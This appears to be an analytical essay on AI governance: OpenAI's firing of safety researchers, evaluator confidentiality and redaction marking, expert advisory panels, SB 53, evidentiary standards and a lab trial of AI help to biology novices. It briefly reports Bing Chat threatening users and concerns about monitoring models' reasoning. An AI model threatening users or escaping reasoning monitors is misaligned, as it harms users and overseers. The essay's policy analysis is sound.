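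OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust, beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also said that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

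The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

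Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and says the company had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers add that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

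Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both sides seem to agree that some of the researchers used Signal, which a company can legitimately forbid even if nobody leaked anything. They disagree about the motive, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normally a good reason for silence, but it is weaker when the former employees are discussing the case publicly and asking for the details.

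The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear he describes would be an understandable reaction. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, by making it easier to show that someone had broken them.

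### How much secrecy is justified?

Confidentiality can help evaluators get honest answers from staff. An engineer may admit that a safeguard works badly if nobody will publish the remark. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have never raised with management. But those employees also need protection from their employer. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the evaluators without OpenAI's knowledge. Even for those on the list, Apollo may have to take a remark to OpenAI for attestation. This reduces the risk of publishing gossip, but it offers the employee little protection because a manager might guess who made the remark.

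Trade secrets are a stronger reason for confidentiality. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach a problem, which a competitor could find more useful than a stolen document. The paper recommends precautions from other industries. In American patent cases, for example, experts inspect a company's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The paper argues that an evaluator under similar restrictions might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at any time.

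These precautions restrict what evaluators can take out of the building and whom they can work for next, but they are not reasons to restrict the conclusions evaluators state publicly.

Some trade secrets are also evidence about safety, and model architecture is the clearest case. A new design may make a model more capable while making its reasoning harder for people to follow. The dismissed researchers say they were worried about this. The design is valuable to competitors, so Anthropic excludes architectures from what its staff share with METR. The facts most relevant to whether humans can still monitor a model may therefore be the ones the company has the strongest commercial reason to hide.

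Withholding information is easiest to defend when the information is dangerous. If evaluators have found a way around a safeguard, publishing the details before the company fixes it would help attackers. This usually justifies only a delay, because once somebody has verified the fix, there is less reason to keep the weakness secret, unless other companies have the same one.

Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reasonably cite this when they insist that evaluators work on the developer's laptops and in its offices. METR also showed the openness it asks of developers by publishing an embarrassing fact about itself.

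Legal risk is a less attractive but real reason for secrecy. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California is suing OpenAI over its safety record, so the company has good reason to think about who might eventually read an evaluator's notes. According to the paper, when assessments are voluntary, only the developers that take part face this risk. That seems to me a better argument for making assessments compulsory than for keeping them secret.

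The argument for publication is that the developer isn't the only one who bears the risk. A private report can help a company repair its systems, but customers, legislators and other researchers can't act on it, check its reasoning or tell whether the company did anything about it. The paper proposes that developers publish a response listing the recommendations they intend to adopt, and then report regularly on their progress. In the summer pilot, by contrast, the public has only OpenAI's word that it fixed the vulnerabilities.

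Supporters of confidentiality can reply that developers will stop inviting evaluators who publish too much. METR and Redwood told readers that this risk had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. No rule about redactions would reveal this kind of restraint, because the evaluators exercise it themselves.

Developers often have good reasons to keep evidence confidential, but they rarely have a good reason to hide that they removed it. A competitor cannot copy a model's architecture from a note saying that a paragraph about it was removed. The main exception is a note that would point attackers to an unfixed weakness, and the evaluator could publish that note later.

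The question of who should settle disputes is harder. No arrangement announced so far gives a neutral outsider the power to decide whether a redaction is justified. The paper suggests taking serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government. A company's own oversight body is not neutral about the company's trade secrets, but it could overrule a manager who had removed something merely because it was embarrassing.

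### The same summary with and without a mark

An invented example shows what readers lose when they cannot see a redaction. Suppose an evaluator has examined a developer's system for monitoring AI agents, and its public summary reads: "We tested the system for three weeks. It detected most of the prohibited actions we attempted. We consider it adequate for current models." The developer has removed a sentence that came between the second and third.

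If the summary does not mark the redaction, it reads like a complete text. Readers who trust the evaluator to control its own conclusions can infer that it considers the system adequate. Readers will probably also infer that the evaluator had no serious reservations, since it mentions none. That second inference is unsafe because the missing sentence might have said that the system had never been tested against the newest models.

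Now suppose that the summary includes a note saying "The developer removed one sentence here to protect security information." Readers learn that something is missing, where it was and what reason the developer gave. They cannot infer that the sentence was unfavourable, because it might only have named a piece of software. But they know that the absence of a caveat proves nothing, and they can ask the developer about the removed sentence.

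The difference is clearer across many reports. In a hypothetical set of 100 favourable summaries, 20 originally contained a serious caveat. Developers removed the caveat from 15 of those, and removed harmless trade secrets from 25 of the other 80.

If nobody marks the redactions, 95 of the summaries appear to have no caveat. The developer has removed a caveat from 15 of these (about 16%), but readers cannot tell which. They can either trust all 95 too much or discount all of them a little, including the 55 that are complete and have no serious caveat.

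If evaluators mark every redaction, readers can trust those 55 unmarked summaries. Another 40 carry a mark, and 15 of these (37.5%) have lost a serious caveat. Marking therefore benefits developers that removed nothing, but it harms the 25 that removed only trade secrets, because readers can't distinguish their summaries from the 15 that omit a serious caveat.

The remedy is to let the evaluator say whether the redacted material was important to its conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face attack, begins by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In 2025, METR also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic on its own models. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic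 had given publicly, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

Readers cannot check such a statement without seeing the missing text, so they have to rely on the evaluator's honesty and judgement. But the evaluator has put its name to a specific claim, and its reputation will suffer if the text becomes public and the claim proves false.

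## Expert panels and commissioned reports: credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Most ministers cannot check the science in a long report on AI, so they have to judge it by other signs, such as who wrote it and who could change it. These signs matter a good deal when a government asks a panel of experts, rather than a single think tank or evaluator, to assess what scientists know.

### Three qualities of usable advice

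Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argue that scientific advice is more likely to affect decisions when it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Their own word for relevance is "salience". In an earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), most of the same team defined the terms:

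- Advice is credible if the people using it think it meets scientific and technical standards.
- It is relevant if it bears on a decision they have to make and arrives in time.
- It is legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of different people's values and interests.

Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are all judgements by a particular audience. In an example from Cash and colleagues, state officials may trust a study of a shrinking aquifer because the state's geological survey has the best geologists and other scientists have reviewed the work. Local landowners may distrust it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land.

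Credibility and legitimacy are easy to confuse because people often judge both by who took part. A panel of ten excellent chemists from one company might be right about the chemistry, but it would be unfair to let them decide which chemicals the company may sell.

Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political interference. If scientists work apart from officials to avoid that suspicion, they may answer questions that no official is asking. This happened to the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty largely ignored.

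Including more groups can make the process fairer, but it may shift the report's focus so far that the report no longer helps the people who wanted it. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, put credibility first by using peer review and vetting participants carefully. Participants from developing countries then asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

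Credibility, relevance and legitimacy sometimes support each other. A centre that forecasts the effects of El Niño on Pacific islands used rainfall and river data from local managers, which made the forecasts more specific and gave the managers more reason to trust them.

This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory. The same step, such as inviting more participants, can raise credibility in one case and lower it in another, and Cash and colleagues admit they have found no formula for the right balance. They believe advice fails if any one quality falls below a threshold, but they cannot say in advance where the threshold is, so after a government ignores a report, someone can always name a quality that was too low. The theory therefore works better as a checklist for designing a panel than as a way to predict which panels will have influence.

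### Boundary organisations and honest brokers

David Guston, a co-author of the 2003 paper, developed the concept of a boundary organisation, which works between science and politics and answers to both. Scientists can reject its work as bad science, and politicians can reject it as useless. People from both sides take part, and professional staff mediate between them. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the idea to the WHO's staff, who help scientists reach agreement and then help decision-makers consider the result.

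Cash and colleagues describe a small example in south-western Nebraska, where farmers appeared to be pumping too much water from an aquifer. A local water district and the county's agricultural adviser organised a computer modelling project. Farmers and state managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model and used peer review to protect its quality.

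The district's manager answered to voters and state agencies, and the agricultural adviser to a county committee and the university. Several Texas water districts had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s, these districts were ready to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

Guston's concept has two sides, but AI policy has at least three, because developers hold much of the knowledge and are also the companies a new law would regulate. A panel needs information from developers, but if it answered to them, it would give power to the businesses under discussion. Guston's concept does not cover how much say developers should have.

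In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts the issue advocate, who narrows a politician's options to a preferred policy, with the honest broker, who widens the options or makes them clearer. An advocate worried about dangerous AI models might explain why the government should license them, while a broker would set out the likely effects of licensing, compulsory disclosure, legal liability and doing nothing. Pielke accepts advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to advocates who present their preferences as neutral science.

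But no adviser can set out every option, and leaving one out narrows the choice without anyone noticing. A broker who never mentioned a ban on certain models would be making a political judgement while appearing neutral. Describing four options evenly can also be unhelpful when the evidence strongly favours one.

### Three reports and the UN panel

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel. The second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

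*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting of scientists, officials and company staff that Singapore organised in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann were two of its three lead writers.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the third report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. He asked the heads of three research institutions, at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to prepare it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) was published in final form in June 2025.

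| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the authors? | Governments gave the mandate, and Bengio leads an independent writing team | Singapore organised the meeting, which had a steering committee of 14 | The governor chose three leaders, and scholars from their institutions helped them |
| Who reviewed the text? | Outside specialists, the advisory panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups | It lists more than 100 contributors but no separate reviewers | 24 named experts, followed by a public request for comments |
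| Could governments or companies change it? | They could comment, but the writers had full discretion | Officials helped to coordinate the writing, and company staff contributed | They could comment, but it mentions no right of approval |
| Does it recommend policy? | No | It calls itself a research agenda, with implications for policymakers | It sets out principles but supports no particular bill |
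| How does it show disagreement? | Ranges of possible outcomes, and a disclaimer that contributors may not share its views | The executive summary stresses agreement and lists open problems, but no dissent | A section summarises criticisms without naming the critics |

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to being a boundary organisation. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat, and the advisory panel gives technical feedback only. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept. This is a good way to get companies' knowledge without giving them control. However, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, is missing from the published list of nominating countries, which includes China.

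The 2026 edition also shows that making a report more relevant can make it less legitimate. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Officials who deal with cyberattacks or biological weapons get a more focused report, but people whose main worry is biased software may reasonably feel that nobody considered their interests.

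Timing is another difficulty for a yearly report. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks that take a person under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length keeps tripling each year, the figure will be badly out of date before the next edition appears.

Bengio and colleagues say that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but a minister cannot learn from the summary how many experts expect each outcome.

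Companies and governments played a much larger part in the Singapore Consensus. Two officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped coordinate the writing, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, sat on the steering committee. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

Few other documents have support from both American and Chinese developers. But the contributors took part as individuals, so none of those companies has promised anything. Agreement was also easier because Casper and Mindermann chose research that they say would benefit every party with little or no competitive disadvantage.

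The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", but some of its priorities would need government action, including worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. The executive summary also calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best safety practices. These may all be good ideas, but they are mild advocacy in Pielke's terms, and the document would be clearer if it labelled them that way.

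Bommasani and colleagues change roles from one page of the California report to the next. In discussing which developers a law should cover, they first act as brokers, explaining the strengths and weaknesses of four kinds of threshold. These are based on the developer's size, the model's cost, the model's test results or its effect on the public.

The report then advises against using general measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model, and against relying only on the computing power used in training. A governor who has asked for help probably wants both the list of options and the advice. The report separates the two clearly enough that a reader can accept one and reject the other.

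The report also has the most informative discussion of disagreement. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. Some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies have done more voluntarily. Others complained that the historical cases were mostly successes, or that outside evaluation was still immature.

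Bommasani and colleagues say they still disagree with many of these criticisms. Because they promised anonymity, readers cannot tell whether the objection to the comparison with tobacco came from the AI companies.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The founding resolution is much less specific about who reviews drafts and how the panel should record dissent, so it is hard to judge the panel on those points.

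The panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy among governments than any of the three reports because the General Assembly appointed it. But it may be less relevant to the most important decisions if the United States ignores it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) thought that the panel's function was still unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might jeopardise its role.

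The same people appear in several of these projects. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on Singapore's steering committee and reviewed the California draft. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both belong to the international report's writing group, and each was a lead writer of one of the other two reports. Markus Anderljung of GovAI reviewed both the California report and the international one.

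A minister who finds that all three reports agree should therefore not count them as three independent opinions.

### From a recommendation to a law

The California report's proposal for reporting "adverse events", or harmful incidents after a model's release, is a good test of influence. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to require developers to report a narrowly defined set of harms and to let users report voluntarily. They compared this to the systems for reporting aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. They disclosed that some of them had helped write an earlier federal recommendation on which the proposal builds.

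In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it lets members of the public report incidents too. These provisions closely resemble the report's recommendations, but the report may not have influenced them.

In this case the report's influence on the bill is documented, not just inferred from the order of events. In July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced that he was expanding it on the basis of the group's recommendations. Until then the bill had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

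Wiener had already included incident reporting in the vetoed SB 1047, so the report's main contribution was probably to revive the idea and shape its details.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protection, and the final law includes it, but it was in SB 53 before the draft report came out, so its inclusion is not evidence that the report influenced the law. The same caution applies to Illinois's audit law. The California report supports independent assessment, but it also mentions that Illinois legislators were already considering annual third-party audits.

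The legislature did not follow Bommasani and colleagues' recommendations on thresholds. They had advised against relying on computing power alone and called general measures of company size undesirable. SB 53 nevertheless defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Newsom had commissioned the report himself, which may explain the outcome more than the quality of the arguments does. A bill based on his own report was harder for him to veto than another bill from Wiener alone. This is an inference about his motives, but it fits the view of Cash and colleagues that legitimacy depends on the audience, since the audience that mattered most here was Newsom.

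### Should a research conference lead?

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, one of the largest and most prestigious AI research conferences, to take the lead in forming scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025.

He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and reaching agreement on what it means. NeurIPS already helps produce evidence, and he considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best summary. He argues that there is no proper mechanism for reaching agreement. The AI summits are too political for this. In 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke there about the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

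The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been proposed as a model for expert panels. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts selects authors for their knowledge and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors seek agreement through discussion rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, describe the rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

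Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. This gives governments a stake in the text while protecting its credibility. None of the three AI reports has a similar procedure, so no government has had to accept their wording.

Bommasani proposes three cheap trials for NeurIPS:

- a standing group that works on consensus throughout the year;
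- a special track for papers that test or build agreement;
- debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers' views before and after it.

He suggests starting with two technical questions that are delaying policy. The first is which evaluations are good enough for a law to rely on. The European Union's AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests those are. The second is how to set thresholds. Some researchers favour computing power as a measure, some reject it, and others would use it only alongside measures closer to the risk.

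Bommasani expects many members to reply that policy is not the conference's job. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that its subject matter has always expanded. This is true, but a paper on regulation represents only its authors' views. If NeurIPS announced a consensus, it would be speaking for thousands of people who had come to present their research.

He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposite views of the future can still agree on the need for better measurements. This reply is more convincing for the quality of tests than for thresholds, because the right threshold depends partly on how much burden a government is willing to place on companies, and scientists have no special authority over that choice.

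The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies supply many of its attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money. He thinks NeurIPS could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to someone else. A large share of attendees would have the same conflict when deciding which tests AI companies must pay for, and excluding them would remove much of the expertise.

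His comparison with the *International AI Safety Report* also weakens his argument. He says the report should not take on consensus-building because summarising the evidence already takes more than a hundred people and dedicated staff many months. NeurIPS would need similar staff and time. He also warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, which is now a reason to wait and see what the UN panel does.

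Finally, a search for consensus may leave out what ministers most need to know. Critics say the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes, where experts can agree, and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani reports this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS statement might therefore firmly recommend a particular coding test but barely address whether humans could lose control of AI systems.

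The surveys avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers in language processing ran a similar one in 2022 that included questions about industry's influence on their field. Respondents to a survey don't have to agree on a text, and the survey could report company employees' answers separately. It would also give a minister a count of how many researchers hold each view, which the summary of the *International AI Safety Report* does not provide.

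## Scientific standards when a decision cannot wait

A minister can learn from a survey how many researchers hold each view, but may have to decide before the researchers know enough to agree. If a model goes on sale next week and the minister waits for more evidence, as an academic could, the minister has in effect decided to allow the sale.

### Research done for a decision

Salter (1988), in *Mandated Science*, examined scientists' role in setting standards. Her term "mandated science" covers science produced or interpreted for public policy. Sheila Jasanoff's 1990 book *The Fifth Branch* brought the rival term "regulatory science" into wide use. Nerlich (2014), in *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, traces the history of both terms and quotes Jasanoff's definition of regulatory science as the knowledge that "serves regulatory decision making".

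The terms "mandated science" and "regulatory science" overlap so much that Nerlich wonders whether they are synonyms. Salter's definition makes clear that a committee that reads published studies for a government is doing mandated science even if it runs no experiments, so the *International AI Safety Report* qualifies. METR's measurements become regulatory science when the European AI Office uses them.

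| | Academic research | Research for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Researchers stop when they are satisfied | Somebody else sets the deadline |
| Sponsor | A university or a research funder | Often the body that must decide, or the company affected |
| Publication | A journal article, usually after peer review | A report to a client, which may stay confidential |
| Proof | Enough to convince other specialists, who can always ask for more data | Enough to choose between the available actions, one of which is doing nothing |

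Jasanoff says that regulatory science aims at "serviceable truth", meaning science good enough for decisions. Its questions also often differ from those that individual disciplines answer. Ed Levy, who worked with Salter, gives the example of an American committee on skin and eye drugs. Toxicologists can test whether a drug is toxic and pharmacologists can measure how the body absorbs it, but each committee member has to vote on whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell, which no single discipline can test.

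The standard of proof is the most contentious difference. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This protects the literature from false alarms, but much less from missed effects, because a small study can easily fail to detect a real one.

When a journal article misses a real effect, the harm is usually small because someone can run a larger study. A regulator can do serious harm either by missing a real effect or by acting on one that doesn't exist. How much evidence is enough therefore depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk. We might reasonably recall a baby food on weaker evidence than we would need to put a new chemical reaction in a textbook. Values affect how much evidence we ask for, but they don't justify changing the measurements.

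Jasanoff goes further and says that all science is biased, because scientists choose experiments they want to pursue. This definition of bias is too broad. METR's choice to study the length of tasks AI agents can complete affects what we know about AI, but it does not make any particular measurement too high or too low. Jasanoff also warns, more usefully, that scientists who advise regulators can become an interested party. An evaluator that would gain work from compulsory testing should expect people to check its standards of proof carefully.

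### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that asking for too much evidence before regulating AI can make the evidence harder to get. The paper was a reply to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. California Governor Gavin Newsom had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

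Their main argument is that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but subtler biases in the model's associations often remain after the insults are fixed.

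A record of success can mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. AI companies also fund much of the research on AI and employ many of the researchers.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They concede that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

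They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States each had only one in force, an AI institute. California and Illinois have since adopted several of the others.

The other side of the dispute has shifted its position. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an article in the journal *Science* by most of the same team, argues that policy must help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Where experts disagree about a risk, the article calls on policymakers to look for ways to speed up research. It also accepts that standards of credible evidence differ between areas of AI policy, according to *Experts call for science- and evidence-based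 AI policy* (Beckwith, 2025). A summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds that policymakers can help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

The two camps now agree about most of what a government should do first, and both want more disclosure, testing and research. They disagree mainly about which mistake is more likely. Bommasani's team worries that governments will commit themselves to strict rules on weak grounds. Casper and colleagues worry that companies will use "we need more evidence" to put off rules of every kind, as tobacco and oil companies did.

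Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which quotations come from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965, the date of the tobacco quotation, there was already strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. Much of the evidence on the most extreme risks of AI does not exist yet, so a sentence that was dishonest about tobacco can be true about AI. Their example of the ozone layer is better, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look.

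Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not list the ties that five of its 17 writers had to AI companies. A later note said only that several writers had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but we still have to answer the article's argument.

Process rules can also have larger downsides than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible", which is fair when registration only means filling in a form. But they also list outside risk assessments, which may cost a million dollars or more and take up the time of evaluators, who are in very short supply. Even if a large developer can easily afford the money, a government should ask what else those evaluators would have been doing.

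### When to act without proof

Neither side says how strong the evidence for a substantive rule should be. Elementary cost-benefit reasoning gives an answer. Let *C* be the cost of a safeguard, *H* the size of a possible harm, *r* the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent, and *p* the probability that the harm occurs without it. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *H*, so the safeguard is worth having when

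*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

A safeguard is worth its cost when the probability of harm exceeds the cost divided by the harm it would avert. For example, a safeguard that costs 1 and would halve a harm of 20 averts 10 if the harm would otherwise occur, so it is worth having when the probability of harm is above 10%. Its expected benefit is 3 at a probability of 30%, but only 0.5 at 5%, in which case the money would do more good elsewhere.

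A 10% probability of harm is far from proof, but someone who thinks the harm is unlikely should still pay for this safeguard, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire. The 10% is also not comparable to the 5% threshold for statistical significance, which concerns how often chance would produce a given result and does not directly measure how probable the harm is.

The rule also helps us decide whether to wait for research. If the probability of harm is 15%, acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.5, because the safeguard prevents 1.5 on average and costs 1. If a perfect test could show whether the harm was coming, we would pay for the safeguard only when we needed it, and the expected net benefit would rise to 1.35 (15% of 9). A free test that arrives in time is therefore worth 0.85, almost as much as the safeguard costs.

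But harm may occur while we wait. If delay meant that a safeguard could avert only a third of the harm it would avert today, waiting would be worth about 0.35, and it would be better to act now. The sensible part of what Casper and colleagues say about process rules is that a duty to report incidents can be very valuable as a test, even if it prevents no harm by itself and nobody knows whether the risk is real.

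The rule depends on an estimated probability, which for new technologies may be little better than a guess. The calculation must also include all the benefits lost because of the safeguard, such as useful research that a cautious model refuses to help with. And the threshold falls towards zero as the assumed harm grows, so an advocate with a sufficiently terrible scenario could justify almost any measure. A minister should be suspicious of a policy that passes only because the assumed harm is human extinction. The same scenario might equally justify several policies that contradict one another.

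### A laboratory trial that settled neither question

Models do very well on written biology tests, but it was unclear how much they would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

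The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, with goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably. The result is therefore weak evidence for the reassuring conclusion that AI made no difference or even got in the way.

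Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed a threefold increase in the odds about a quarter of the time. A null result from this trial should therefore not reassure anyone that AI has no effect.

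Other results weakly suggest that AI did help. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given their model and data, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between a moderate hindrance and a large help. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task, and a 77.8% probability that it does on the central sequence.

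If we treat the estimate as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the published interval implies about an 86% chance that the true figure is above 1, which is consistent with the 85.5%.

This result does not prove danger, partly because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing that few people had finished. It therefore deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance. Their tasks also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Most importantly, an 85% chance that AI helps a beginner with a typical task is very different from an 85% chance of an attack.

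The trial does not prove safety either. It had too few successes to rule out a doubling, the models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Under the decision rule, a result between these two can still matter. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, also wrote the GovAI estimate, which starts with a 0.15% yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If we assume, very crudely, that AI multiplies this risk by the same 1.42, it rises to about 0.21%. At Righetti's assumed death toll, that means roughly 900 extra expected deaths a year, which would justify quite an expensive safeguard.

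This is my calculation, not a finding of the trial. The effect could be larger, because an attacker needs more than one task to go well, or much smaller, because an attacker may fail for reasons that AI does not affect. At the lower end of the interval, AI would reduce the risk. But an official who treats "no significant effect" as no effect is assuming an increase of zero, which the data support less well than a modest increase.

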